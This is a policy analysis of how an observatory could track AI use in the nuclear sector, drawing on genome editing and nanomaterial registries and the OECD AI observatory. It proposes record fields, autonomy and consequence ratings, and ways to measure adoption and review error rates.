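WHO's *Human Genome Editing Registry* (2020) explains that researchers submit their trials to ordinary national and regional registries. WHO collects those entries in one database, and its genome editing registry is a filter that picks out the ones containing words such as "CRISPR" or "gene editing", so nobody can register a trial with it directly. WHO doesn't compel anyone to supply the underlying entries, although some national laws and many medical journals require registration.

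This design is cheap and adds no paperwork. Pink Sheet's *WHO OKs New Genome Editing Registry, Calls For Governance Framework* reported that the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group, welcomed the registry as less burdensome than it had expected. But the filter can search only what people have written, in the words they chose. WHO warned that it would produce false positives and miss relevant trials.

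*Inadequate reporting quality of registered genome editing trials* tested this in November 2020. Its three investigators took trials from the WHO registry and two published reviews, then discarded duplicates, laboratory studies and wrongly identified entries. Of the 81 trials left, 13 appeared only in the reviews, so the filter had missed at least 16 percent. The entries were also poor, and four-fifths did not state how the editing tool reached the cells. For one cancer trial, the registry recorded no deaths, but the published article reported that 11 of the 12 participants had died of their tumours within two years.

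Recent totals differ widely:

- Borham, Elgarhy and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*, count 93 studies since 2015 in WHO's trial database, 48 of them since 2021.
- Li and Li (2026), in *Individualized and Platform-Designated Gene-Editing Studies in the Registered Clinical Record*, found 148 eligible studies on 17 September 2026 in the American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, alone.
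- CRISPR Medicine News' *CMN Clinical Trials Global Report 2026 Sample* (2026) puts the number of trials that this trade publication had identified by January 2026 at about 300.

The lowest figure is probably an undercount. It implies 45 studies from 2015 to 2020, but the 2020 test had already found 68 genuine trials through the WHO registry, and only a few of those are likely to date from before 2015. The other two figures differ partly because they cover different registries and partly because people must decide what counts. Li and Li excluded 64 of the 212 records their search returned, including one on a gene-edited malaria parasite and one on gene-edited food. They screened every record twice, once with fixed rules and once with a language model, and the two screenings gave different results for 27. "AI in nuclear work" is a much vaguer category than "gene editing trial", so a keyword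 search of nuclear documents would probably do worse.

A trial registry also misses gene editing done outside trials. In February 2025 a baby with a severe metabolic disorder received an editing treatment designed for his own mutation, under a special single-patient permission. The case was among the most discussed in the field, yet Li and Li's search returned no records of that kind of permission. WHO planned to add laboratory research on embryos and germline cells in a second phase, which its description of the registry still puts in the future. A nuclear observatory that relied on licensing documents would have a similar gap, because engineers do not apply for a licence to draft a report with a chatbot.

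Finally, some people want to be on a register because it makes their work look approved. Medical Xpress (2021) quotes WHO's expert group as saying that some stem cell clinics had "deliberately misused clinical trial registries" by listing their procedures as if they were properly approved trials. The group wanted an ethics committee to approve every registered editing study, but only 13 of the 81 trials in the 2020 test gave an approval date or document number. A software company could similarly advertise its product as "listed by the nuclear AI observatory". To prevent this, the observatory could refuse to name products, or state on every entry that nobody has checked the tool's safety.

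### France's compulsory declaration of nanomaterials

R-Nano, the French register, is at the other extreme. Since 2013, every company that makes, imports or distributes more than 100 grams of a nanomaterial in a year has had to file a separate declaration for each substance, giving its identity, quantity, uses and professional customers. The ministry's annual report, *Éléments issus des déclarations des substances à l’état nanoparticulaire* (2026), counts 9,799 declarations from 1,092 French companies and organisations in 2025, covering about 340,000 tonnes.

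Although the law required declarations, the register took time to fill. In the first year 670 French organisations made 3,409 declarations, and a year later 1,490 organisations made 10,417. A founder should expect an incomplete first year and not mistake a jump in the second for a boom in use. The number of organisations has since fallen by about a quarter, and it is unclear from the counts alone whether fewer companies handle nanomaterials or fewer obey the law.

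The most useful feature for nuclear AI is how declarations pass down the supply chain. A manufacturer declares the technical details once and receives a number. Its distributor quotes that number instead of repeating the details, and can see only the chemical name. Similarly, a software company that sells the same assistant to 30 plants could declare the model and its version once, and each plant could describe its own use under the same number without learning the supplier's secrets. If somebody later found a fault in that version, the register's staff would know which plants to warn.

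This system also copies mistakes, because customers import invalid data from their suppliers' declarations, according to the ministry's report. Companies also enter many useless answers of their own, such as "Xxxxx", "4675", a single full stop and more than a dozen versions of "not applicable" in the box for describing "other" types of article. In 2022 the register's managers stopped companies at the top of the supply chain from answering "information unavailable" in some fields, but according to the report, it will take several years of data to judge the effect.

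The register has provided information that informal inquiries could not have. Five types of substance, led by silica and carbon black, make up 99 percent of the tonnage produced in France. Agriculture, forestry and fishing is the most frequently declared sector of use. But health agencies have requested extracts only a little more than 28 times since 2013, or about twice a year, for work such as studying construction workers' exposure to titanium dioxide.

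One reason may be that the register was built mainly to trace substances. Anses, the French health and safety agency that manages it, reviewed how the data could be used. Its *Exploitation des données issues de la déclaration annuelle* (2025) concludes that the register describes the substances in fine detail but gives only a fragmentary picture of their uses, the sites involved and the conditions in which people are exposed. Santé publique France's *Report on the EpiNano National Program* likewise calls the number of potentially exposed workers "undetermined". The authorities can demand toxicity and exposure data from the companies, but had never done so by January 2026.

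Anses recommended making health risk assessment an explicit purpose of the register and collecting a separate declaration from each site. Both changes would have been easier to make at the start. A nuclear register that recorded only which company had bought which model would have the same problem, because the risk depends on how staff at each plant use the model.

### The OECD's AI policy observatory

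The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, opened its AI Policy Observatory in February 2020. Government contacts voluntarily describe their countries' AI strategies, laws and programmes in a common format, and the OECD publishes the entries in a searchable database. By 2024 the database held more than 1,000 policy initiatives from about 70 countries and territories and the European Union. The observatory also publishes outside suppliers' data on AI research, jobs and investment, and monitors AI incidents.

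Its main lesson is that governments will volunteer information about their own policies, most of which are public anyway and reflect well on them. Asking for this is much easier than asking a plant manager to describe an unapproved use of a chatbot. Relying on governments to report their own policies also causes the database's weaknesses. An entry shows that a government has announced a programme, but the programme may have achieved little or ended years ago, and the completeness of a country's list depends on how diligent its contacts are. Because the database contains policies, it has little information about which organisations use AI or for what.

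This is a better model for the nuclear plan's fourth step, tracking rules and policy, than anything in genome editing. Only about 30 countries run nuclear power plants, so one part-time researcher could probably keep up with what their regulators publish on AI. A founder with very little money could start with this step and have something useful to show within months.

The OECD also worked in the opposite order from the one Verma and Williams propose. Its member governments adopted AI principles in May 2019, and its observatory opened nine months later, partly to help countries put them into practice. The people who run the database did not have to negotiate the norms, which governments had already accepted.

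### Forum, register or statistical service

A founder can choose among three kinds of observatory. A forum is a place for people to discuss what they want from the technology, a register has an entry for each named use, and a statistical service estimates how common different uses are without identifying anyone.

A forum needs no legal powers and can start with a single grant. It is the only one of the three that can address questions of value, such as whether a reactor should ever run without operators. Its main expenses are staff time and travel, but it tends to be slow, as the genome editing observatory was. A regulator also cannot learn from a forum whether five plants or fifty let AI decide which repairs can wait.

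A register is most useful when something goes wrong, because its staff can find everyone who uses the faulty tool. It has to be nearly complete to do that, which almost certainly means making it compulsory. It also needs precise definitions, staff to check entries and answer questions, and inspectors to find organisations that never declared their tools. R-Nano received 178 enquiries in the five months of its 2025 reporting period, most of them about access to accounts. Nuclear power would be easier to cover in one respect, because regulators already know all of the few hundred plants. Universities, design firms and software suppliers would be harder to reach, but a register limited to licensed plants would miss the design choices that Verma and Williams worry about most.

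A statistical service can work with a sample and promise anonymity, so people have less reason to hide embarrassing uses of AI. It suits the questions that are hardest to answer today, such as how widespread AI is in nuclear work and how fast it is spreading. The staff have to ask the same questions for years to measure a trend, even as the tools change, and they need enough replies from the right people for the figures to be reliable. If they discover a dangerous practice, they can publish a general warning, but they cannot tell the regulator which plant to visit without breaking their promise of anonymity.

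That promise is the first thing to suffer when one body attempts all three. An engineer who has just received a compulsory form from the observatory asking for his plant's name will hesitate before answering its anonymous survey. Setting norms makes the problem worse. Suppose that staff at 40 of 100 plants act on AI summaries without checking them, and staff at 36 of those plants admit it in the first survey. The observatory then holds a workshop where participants agree that an engineer must check every summary. In the next survey, staff at only 12 plants admit to skipping the check. The practice appears to have fallen by two-thirds, but it may not have changed at all. Staff may just be less willing to admit it to an organisation that has declared it wrong.

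The jobs also compete for money and attention. Organisers cannot put off a summit that has a date and invited speakers, but nobody outside the office notices if a database goes another month without an update. That may help explain why the genome editing observatory spent so much more effort on convening people than on gathering information.

Large organisations can take on all these functions by keeping them separate internally. The OECD runs a database, an incident monitor and expert groups, but it has a permanent secretariat and government funding. Verma and Williams have described no such backing. Founders with a grant but no legal mandate would do best to start with the statistical service, plus a modest database of rules. They could still hold workshops to find out what the public wants the survey to cover. They could leave the norms to the Nuclear Energy Agency or to national regulators,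 who could draw on the survey results. Regulators would also have the power to enforce what they decide.

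## What to record about each use of AI in the nuclear sector

An anonymous survey and a public register would both consist of use records, each describing one use of AI at one site or organisation in the same fixed fields. Survey staff would store respondents' names separately. The observatory should choose the fields carefully from the start, because in five years it won't be able to ask a retired engineer which version of a model she relied on.

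A field is worth including only if different answers would lead somebody to act differently. Every extra question reduces the number of replies, and people who see no point in a question tend to answer it badly, like the companies that typed "Xxxxx" into France's nanomaterials register.

### Deciding what counts as AI

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) give a usable definition of AI in their joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They define it as technologies that can learn from data or experience to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence. Conventional automation follows rules that engineers wrote in advance, as when a reactor's protection system starts automatically because a measurement has crossed a fixed limit. The NRC's *AI Strategic Plan* for 2023 to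 2027 (NUREG-2261) makes the same distinction. In what the plan calls an autonomous system, training on data determines both when the system acts and what it does.

News about reactor control often leaves it unclear whether a project uses a system that learned from data. Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, reports that engineers at Purdue University changed a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, a first for the United States. But "remote" and "automated" could also describe a household thermostat that its owner adjusts by phone, so these terms don't establish whether Purdue's controller had learned anything from data.

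China's ADANES (accelerator-driven advanced nuclear energy system) plan is also hard to classify. A particle accelerator would supply neutrons to a reactor that cannot sustain a chain reaction without them. That doesn't require AI, so the plan belongs in the records only if its designers name a control task that AI will perform. PROMETHEUS, a project of Idaho National Laboratory and the chipmaker NVIDIA, is easier to classify because POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026) describes it as a demonstration of an autonomous reactor driven by AI.

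The record should therefore offer three answers: contains AI, conventional automation only, and undetermined. Staff can return to the undetermined cases when somebody publishes a technical description. If they had to choose yes or no, they would probably count too many projects as AI, because a project with "AI" in its publicity attracts more attention.

They also can't rely on searching for "artificial intelligence". The NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that, under an executive order of 29 September 2026, the American regulator is replacing that term with "super intelligence", or SI, in its communications. The technology is the same, but a search for the old term will miss the newer documents. The WHO's genome editing registry missed trials because of its keyword filter, even though no government had changed the vocabulary.

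### Describing the tool and its job

Two document assistants from the Californian company Atomic Canyon show what these fields need to capture. Neutron Enterprise searches a single plant's files. In November 2024, the company announced its installation at Diablo Canyon in California, reportedly the first on-site use of generative AI at an American nuclear plant. The Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, or NIVA, searches documents from across the industry. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, it became available in August 2026 to commercial plants belonging to the industry bodies that helped develop it.

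**Life-cycle stage.** The record needs one entry for the plant's stage, from design to decommissioning, and another for the AI system's. *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, a September 2025 technical report from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), divides the AI system's life cycle into design, development, deployment, and maintenance with quality monitoring. The report offers advice and does not represent a consensus of IAEA member states, but its headings are a convenient common vocabulary. A finished tool that helps to design a reactor is late in its own life cycle but early in the plant's, and a mistake in it could persist in concrete and steel for sixty years. An experimental tool at an old plant is at an early stage itself, and staff can switch it off at short notice.

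The **task** entry should name what the tool produces and the decision somebody makes with it, such as "summarises a pump's past faults; planner decides whether the repair can wait". "Document search" is too vague. Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power* gives the aim at Diablo Canyon as cutting document searches from hours to seconds. That describes a benefit, but a regulator would still need to know what the engineers were searching for.

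**Type of model.** Both assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search model finds stored passages close in meaning to the question and a language model writes an answer from them. A record should name both models, because the search may miss the one report that mattered, or the language model may misstate a report that the search found. NIVA's search model is FERMI, a family of models that Atomic Canyon developed with Oak Ridge National Laboratory and released openly, so outsiders can test it. The launch coverage does not name NIVA's language model.

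Some systems mix AI with older methods. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes research at Argonne National Laboratory that combines an existing diagnostic tool, PRO-AID, with generative AI that presents the diagnosis in plain language. The explanation could be wrong even if the diagnosis is right, so an investigator would want a separate entry for each part.

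**Supplier.** The record should have separate fields for the company that sells the application, the company that makes the underlying model and the company that hosts it, because one name is rarely enough. For example, Westinghouse, which designs and services reactors, runs all its AI applications on its own systems, HiVE and the assistant bertha. It built them with the data company Databricks and has a partnership with Google Cloud (Westinghouse 2025). A plant that buys such a tool depends on every company involved in supplying it.

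**Data.** Atomic Canyon trained FERMI on more than 53 million pages from the American regulator, but NIVA answers questions from a separate collection of industry documents. Training data affect which passages the software treats as relevant, and the searched collection limits what it can find. A plant can fill a gap in the collection by adding last week's event report, without retraining the software. The IAEA report treats permission to use data and fitness for the purpose as separate topics, and the record should also keep them separate. For example, an engineer may have permission to use vibration readings that are unsuitable because they came from a different kind of pump.

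**Version changes.** The three regulators warn that performance can decline through data drift, when conditions at the plant move away from the model's training data, or through model drift, when the model no longer represents the process it was built to describe. They also note that a test result soon becomes obsolete if the system keeps changing in use. The record should include the version, the date of the last change, and whether the plant repeated its tests afterwards.

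Putting existing software to a new use can matter as much as introducing new software. The regulators give the example of a camera system that watches for fire in an auxiliary building. The lighting, layout and consequences are all different in a room of safety equipment, so the observatory should open a new record if the system is moved there, even though the move may look like an easy extension.

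### Autonomy and consequence

The American regulator's plan has five levels, which it calls notional. Higher levels may call for more regulatory scrutiny.

| Level | Who decides | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI not used | People | Nothing |
| 1: Insight | People, with a machine's assistance | Optimisation, guidance or office work that would not affect plant safety, security or control |
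| 2: Collaboration | People, who vet the machine's recommendations and carry them out | Makes recommendations that could affect safety, security or control |
| 3: Operation | The machine, under human supervision | Makes decisions and conducts operations that could affect safety, security or control |
| 4: Fully autonomous | The machine, without human intervention | Operates, controls and adapts in ways that could affect safety, security or control |

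This scale combines the question of what is at stake, which is the main difference between Levels 1 and 2, with the question of who decides, which separates Levels 2 and 3. AI that runs the heating in a visitor centre without supervision does not fit any level, because Levels 3 and 4 both assume a possible effect on the plant.

In their joint paper, the three regulators separate the questions and get four regions.

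| If the AI fails | People decide, with AI help (Levels 1 and 2) | AI decides (Levels 3 and 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no effect on safety or security | Region one | Region two |
| Possibly a significant effect | Region three: people can verify the output before acting, as with tools for designing or maintaining safety systems | Region four: people may not have time to verify it, as with AI-optimised control and protection |

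The regions are clearer but coarse, since a tool that only finds documents and one that recommends postponing a repair can both fall into region three. An observatory should record both the level and the region, because regulators already use them, and add one sentence on the worst plausible result if the output is wrong and nobody notices.

That sentence has to cover effects beyond the equipment the AI is used on. In an example from the joint paper, AI analyses maintenance data for a plant's turbine, which is not a safety system, and finds tasks that staff could skip. With less maintenance, the turbine shuts down unexpectedly more often. Each shutdown can force the reactor to shut down too, which puts extra demand on its safety systems. Someone who considered only the turbine would record this use under region one.

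The reverse mistake is possible with fuel forecasts. Operators of a boiling water reactor must keep the heat from the fuel within thermal limits so that the rods do not overheat. Engineers use physics software to plan the fuel load for a whole operating cycle, but its predictions differ somewhat from later instrument readings, so they leave a margin and may load more fuel than they need. Machine learning can forecast the difference from earlier cycles. Blue Wave AI Labs makes such a tool, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has recognized the company's work, as reported in the American Nuclear Society's *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award*.

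A wrong thermal-limit forecast would probably lose the plant money rather than endanger it, as long as the plant's calculation of its actual thermal margins remains independent of the forecast. The plant makes that calculation throughout the cycle, so operators would normally see the problem and reduce power. Two careful people could still put this tool in different regions, and the sentence on consequences would show why. To find out how often raters disagree, the observatory should have a second person rate a sample of records without seeing the first rating.

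Document assistants are also hard to rate. 凤凰网's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026) reports that Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, expects people to keep making the operating decisions for a very long time. This rules out Levels 3 and 4 but leaves open whether his products belong at Level 1 or Level 2. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that NIVA is meant to support better-informed decisions and problem-solving. The same software is at Level 1 when an engineer uses it to prepare a training talk and at Level 2 when she uses it to decide whether a noisy safety pump can run until Monday.

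### Who checks, and what people stop doing

The record should state who checks the AI system's output, what they compare it with, whether a procedure requires the check, and whether they do it before anyone acts. Recording only that a human reviews the output would reveal little, because that is true of almost all systems. The three regulators describe opposite failures, in which staff either distrust an AI system and second-guess everything it produces or trust it so completely that the check becomes a formality.

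Tools differ in how much they help staff check their answers. According to Czeszumska (2026), in *AI in Action*, TroubleBot, a trial assistant from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) for diagnosing equipment faults, produces a table of evidence for and against each explanation, with the document, page and text behind each item. Nuclear Engineering International reports that NIVA's answers carry citations that staff can follow. Citations help staff catch a misquoted document but are much less useful for catching a missing one. An engineer can confirm all five cited reports and never learn that a sixth describes the same fault ending in a fire. Someone has to run a separate search, at least occasionally, to catch such omissions.

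Test results belong in this field too, with their definitions. Czeszumska reports that an EPRI assistant for decommissioning answered 80 percent of expert-chosen test questions "correctly or partially correctly". The usable share could be well below 80 percent, since a partly correct instruction for cutting up a radioactive pipe may be worse than none. A use record should therefore count correct, partly correct and wrong answers separately. This was an early test of an unfinished tool, and EPRI deserves credit for presenting a number.

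The next field, human tasks removed, is the best direct sign of embedding. In ultrasonic inspection, for example, inspectors send sound waves into metal to find cracks and then examine large amounts of data, most of which show nothing wrong. EPRI's tool picks out the regions that need closer review so that inspectors can concentrate on those. They may well find more cracks this way, because tired people miss things. But they spend less time examining the data the software did not flag, so they are less likely to find a crack there. The record should state whether anyone still examines a random sample of the unflagged data.

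As a follow-up, the observatory should ask when staff last did the job without the tool. If the answer is "last month, in a drill", the plant can cope when the tool fails, but if it is "before 2027", an inspector has reason to visit. The regulators' paper likewise recommends keeping a minimum level of qualification in jobs that AI assists.

### Effects on safety, security and safeguards

Each record needs separate boxes for safety, security and safeguards, with room in each for a benefit and a drawback. The boxes must distinguish "no effect" from "not examined". Most safeguards entries would be "not examined".

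The security box should be completed for office tools too, although operators may be tempted to skip it. An AI assistant that cannot control the reactor can still store its drawings. An analysis of gaps in American regulatory guides in Nuclear Engineering International recommends thorough cybersecurity testing of AI systems whether or not they belong to a safety system.

The safeguards concern comes from *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. The report argues that licensing tools need project-specific data, and that supplying this data gives nuclear know-how to AI companies with no experience of classifying it. The risk depends on which documents leave the plant and where the model runs. Neutron reduces the exposure by searching a plant's private servers, whereas a general chatbot in a web browser would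 be much riskier. The data and hosting fields would distinguish the two.

### Which systems are in use

Status needs its own field, because companies announce far more than they install. The field could have four values: announced, under test, in routine use, and withdrawn. The table applies these values to systems from 2025 and 2026. The regulators have not rated these systems, so the levels and regions are estimates from public descriptions.

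| System | Status | AI or automation | Level and region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron at Diablo Canyon | In use | AI | 1 or 2; one or three |
| NIVA, search assistants | In use | AI | 1 or 2; one or three |
| NIVA, troubleshooting assistant | In development | AI | 2; three |
| Thermal-limit forecasting | In use | AI with physics software | 2; one or three |
| Licence drafting at US national laboratories | Reported as under way in July 2026 | AI | 2; three |
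| Purdue power-control test | One experiment | Automation; AI undetermined | None unless it contains AI |
| PROMETHEUS | Announced | AI | 4; four |
| ADANES | Planned | Undetermined | None yet |

The least glamorous uses of AI in the nuclear sector are the most advanced. ScottMadden reports that core optimisation, which includes thermal-limit forecasting, has run across whole fleets for several operating cycles, with publicly documented fuel savings. Reactor control is less advanced, though headlines may suggest otherwise. *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, 2026) describes a single partnership between Microsoft and the US Department of Energy that covers both automated control and licensing paperwork at the national laboratories. An observatory should split that partnership into at least two records, because a reviewer can correct a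 draft licensing document before it is used, but a faulty control signal may take effect before anyone can check it.

Planned dates also slip. In March 2026 the organisers of NIVA planned to finish its troubleshooting module by mid-year, but the module was still in development at the August launch, with a pilot due later in the year. A record copied from the March plan and never updated would list a tool that no plant had.

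### A worked record for NIVA

Each use record covers one use of AI at one organisation. This example covers the use of NIVA's Operating Experience Assistant at Constellation Energy, an early adopter, where it helps staff find reports of past events and faults at other plants. The entries draw on the launch coverage and on *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a presentation to the American regulator's AI symposium. "Empty" marks information not found in these public sources.

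| Field | Public information | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Constellation Energy, with 21 reactors at 12 plants | Empty: which plants and how many staff use it |
| Status | Available since August 2026, after a six-month pilot | Empty: date of first routine use |
| Life-cycle stage | Plant in operation; AI system deployed | Nothing |
| Task | Finds relevant past events by meaning and answers questions about them | Empty: decisions that staff base on the answers |
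| Type of model | FERMI finds the records | Empty: model that writes the answers |
| Supplier | Atomic Canyon | Empty: supplier of the second model; hosting company |
| Autonomy | Probably Level 2 when staff are solving a plant problem | Empty: Constellation's own rating |
| Consequence if wrong | Staff could overlook a known fault in safety equipment; probably region three | Empty: Constellation's own assessment |
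| Who checks and how | Users can follow citations | Empty: whether they must; error rate |
| Data | The industry's event database, IRIS, and documents from three industry bodies | Empty: how often the collection is updated |
| Version changes | None published | Empty: version, last change, repeat tests |
| Human tasks removed | The developer aims for less time searching | Empty: whether staff still search or read originals themselves |
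| Safety | Could bring a forgotten lesson to the right engineer | Empty: any measured effect |
| Security | The pilot required a login | Empty: results of security tests |
| Safeguards | None published | Empty: whether anyone has assessed them |

Only one of the fifteen rows is complete. The public information is best on what the tool does, who makes it and which documents it searches, all of which help to promote it. It is weakest on errors, versions and how users check the output, which an investigator would need to know after a failure. These gaps don't mean that Constellation or Atomic Canyon neglects such matters. Austin's presentation warns that all its screenshots show unverified output, so the people running the pilot clearly knew that it needed checking. But an observatory that relied on press releases would collect little more than product descriptions.

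A plant's AI manager could fill most of the gaps in an hour or so. Atomic Canyon could supply the model, version and hosting details once on behalf of all its customers, as manufacturers do in France's nanomaterials register.

### The dispute over AI-written licensing documents

To get a license for a nuclear plant, an operator has to show the regulator, over thousands of pages, that it understands and controls the risks. Developers want generative AI to draft some of those pages. Guerra and Khlaaf quote a Microsoft proposal that calls licensing the biggest bottleneck for new projects. They list efforts by Westinghouse, the Idaho and Oak Ridge national laboratories, and Lloyd's Register, which is working with Microsoft on nuclear power for ships.

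Developers argue that AI produces a draft and experts remain responsible for it. Lloyd's Register describes documents "ready for review and refinement" by licensing engineers. Much of the text in an application is routine, and senior engineers have always corrected drafts by junior colleagues. The regulator then examines the result. On this view, several qualified people would have to miss a mistake by the AI before it could do harm.

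Guerra and Khlaaf make two main objections. The first is that an operator comes to understand its plant by writing the documents. An engineer who works out why two pumps cannot fail together learns something she would not learn by approving a paragraph about it. The second is that fluent text is hard to review well. People tend to trust a machine's output, a habit known as automation bias, and even experts have trouble seeing subtle errors and omissions. Careful checking might therefore take longer than writing the document unaided.

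Some of Guerra and Khlaaf's evidence is weak for judging the tools of late 2026. They cite a 2024 test in which GPT-4o and a Claude model correctly answered fewer than half of a set of short factual questions. Those models are old and answered from memory, whereas licensing tools can look up the documents. Guerra and Khlaaf compare these scores with the 95 to 99 percent reliability expected of nuclear systems, but quiz scores and equipment reliability are different measures. They also cite a trial in which AI made experienced programmers 19 percent slower, but the trial used early-2025 tools and included no nuclear engineers.

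Their best support is a March 2025 NASA review of proposals to use language models in safety arguments. The review found no studies of how automation affects the people who supervise it, and warned that the change in their role might "set the human up to fail". The lack of studies does not show that human review fails, but it leaves the developers without evidence for the one safeguard their case depends on.

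Both sides therefore need to know how many errors reviewers miss, which a ticked box marked "human reviewed" doesn't show. A laboratory could estimate this by having two experts review the same draft without conferring. Suppose the first finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, including 8 of the first expert's 12. The second expert caught two-thirds of the errors the first found. If she also caught two-thirds of all the errors, her 10 are two-thirds of a total of about 15. Together the two found 14, so about one remains.

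The method assumes that the experts' mistakes are independent. If smooth prose causes both of them to miss the same errors, the estimate will be too low. The laboratory can test for this by adding errors to the draft of the kind that language models make, and counting how many the experts miss. It should do the same with drafts that people wrote, since those contain errors as well, and record the total hours for writing and review.

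If reviewers miss no more errors in the AI drafts than in human ones, and the work takes fewer hours, Guerra and Khlaaf's second objection is much weaker. If they miss more, promising human review is not enough. The result would not answer the first objection, so the record should also state which parts AI drafted. An operator loses very little understanding when a machine writes the description of the local climate, but could lose a great deal when it writes the argument that the reactor can survive an earthquake. Guerra and Khlaaf criticise the proposals for treating licensing as a matter of format and language, and this entry would show whether the laboratories do so in practice.

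The observatory should also record how the regulator uses AI. The NRC presents AI as a way to strengthen its review of complex licence applications, and its *FY26 AI Strategic Plan* covers how it intends to use AI in its work. If an applicant drafts an application with a language model and the regulator checks it with the same model, the review may miss the same problems that the draft did.

### When many plants depend on one supplier

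Common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several things at once, is an old concern in the nuclear sector. The three regulators note that it can happen when several reactor sites use the same AI system. Engineers usually guard against such failures inside a plant by installing different kinds of equipment, but nobody at a single plant can do this for the whole industry.

American plants already share suppliers. The operators of most of the country's 94 reactors have accepted an offer of AI this year, according to IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). Nuclearn, another specialist firm, supplies both conventional power plants and NuScale, which designs small reactors. NuScale's chief technology officer told Nuclear Engineering International that the tools would help its teams work more efficiently. A flaw in one company's software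 could therefore affect the maintenance of old reactors and the design of new ones.

Counting only sellers can hide how many plants depend on the same model. Suppose 60 plants use three AI assistants from different sellers, with 20 plants using each. If two of the assistants send their questions to the same language model, a fault in that model affects 40 plants, not just 20. The supplier fields must therefore include the underlying model and the host. Each company and model also needs a fixed identifier, because otherwise one record will list "Microsoft", another "Azure" and a third only "chatbot" for the same system.

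Shared parts also weaken checks. An engineer at Diablo Canyon might ask Neutron about a faulty valve and then confirm the answer with NIVA. The two have different names and search different documents, but NIVA runs on the Neutron platform, and POWER Magazine reported that Atomic Canyon would build its open-source search model into Neutron. If that model misreads an abbreviation, both assistants may overlook the same report, and the engineer would wrongly think she had a second opinion. Linked records for the two assistants would show her what they share, so she would know to search the archive another way.

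Dependence on one supplier has advantages. More users find more faults, and the company can correct them everywhere at once. A small plant could not afford to test a model as thoroughly as a whole industry can. Lauderdale told POWER Magazine that people in the industry kept telling him an accident at any plant is an accident at every plant, which he considers a reason for their unusual openness with data. The observatory therefore does not need to limit any supplier's share. It should be able to identify, within a day of learning about a fault, which plants use the affected version, what they use it for, and which can still do the work without it.

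## Measuring how widely AI is used

Use records show what each AI tool does. To find out how far AI has spread, the observatory also has to count users, so it must decide when a plant qualifies as a user. The plant's managers may have received an offer, signed a contract, installed software that nobody opens, or reorganised their work around the software, and any of these may appear as "adoption" in a press release.

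### Five steps of adoption

| Step | Test | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Offered | The supplier would let the site have the tool | Supplier's announcement |
| Licensed | The site has the right to use it, by contract or membership | Contract or purchase record |
| Installed | Staff can log in, and the tool can reach the documents or data it needs | The site's IT records |
| Used weekly | A stated share of the intended staff used it for real work in each of the last four weeks | Software logs, staff survey |
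| Relied on | Without the tool, staff would have to delay work, drop it or bring in extra people | A drill without the tool |

The last step is embedding, when staff would struggle without the tool. The number of sites can fall quickly from one step to the next. Of 54 sites, suppliers might have made offers to 50, signed up 35 and connected 25, while staff used the tool every week at 12 and it was embedded at three. A journalist could truthfully report adoption at 93 percent of sites or at 6 percent, depending on which step they counted.

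Sites can also skip steps. An engineer who pastes a fault report into a free chatbot every week is a weekly user, even if the plant has not licensed any AI tools. The observatory should therefore measure each step directly instead of inferring it from another.

### What the claims about American plants support

In October 2026 IEEE Spectrum reported that nearly all of the 94 American reactors had been offered AI and that most had accepted. Accepting could mean signing a contract, joining a trial or gaining access through a membership, so it does not show that anyone at those reactors has used the tool recently. The article, as quoted by Slashdot, adds that humans oversee the language models of the two suppliers it discusses and that the models are kept well away from plant operations. Even heavy use would therefore mostly involve searching and paperwork.

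One of those offers is NIVA, which has been open to all member plants since August. Nuclear Engineering International called this a "fleetwide rollout" that moved AI into "everyday operational use". But the same article reports that the developer, Atomic Canyon, will spend some of its new funding on connecting NIVA to operators' isolated networks, so many plants may not have that connection yet. The launch coverage names only Constellation as a user, and one of the company's senior vice presidents told World Nuclear News that it was "exploring" how AI tools could help employees. Three other American operators had seats on the project's oversight committee, according to Austin, which shows that they were interested but not that they use NIVA.

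Counts from suppliers are hard to compare because they use different units. In September 2025 Nuclearn (2025) announced that its technology was in use in more than 60 North American reactors. Kurrant's *Nuclearn Raises $10.5 Million to Advance AI in Nuclear Operations* gave a worldwide total of over 65. A year later Nuclearn told IEEE Spectrum that it had more than 65 partners in the United States alone. These figures do not establish growth, because the earlier ones count reactors and the last counts partners. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2024), the industry's trade association, found that 20 companies operated all 94 American reactors, so most of the 65 partners cannot be separate operating companies. Some may be individual plants, and at least one, NuScale, is a developer with no reactor running.

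The reactor count is also ambiguous. According to the business research firm Sacra, Nuclearn charges an annual subscription for each reactor and sells its tools separately. If the company counted subscriptions, "deployed in 60 reactors" means that operators had bought at least one tool for each of 60 reactors. Two reactors on the same site would count twice, even if the same engineers looked after both.

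In *AI at work*, Burkett (2025) reported that Southern Nuclear, which runs reactors in the American South, had more than 850 active users of Microsoft's Copilot assistant and thousands of documented uses. Burkett, a communications manager at the company, does not define "active" or give the number of staff. A total of 850 users would be most of the people with access to Copilot if 1,000 had it, but only about a fifth if 4,000 did. Burkett also describes an assistant for searching past events, introduced in June 2025, as an integral part of the toolkit of teams that respond to problems. This comes close to saying that the teams rely on it, but Burkett does not explain what they do when it is unavailable.

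| Claim | Highest step it supports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all 94 reactors received an offer | Offered | Which tools |
| Most accepted | Probably licensed | What accepting involved |
| NIVA is available to all member plants | Offered | Number of plants connected |
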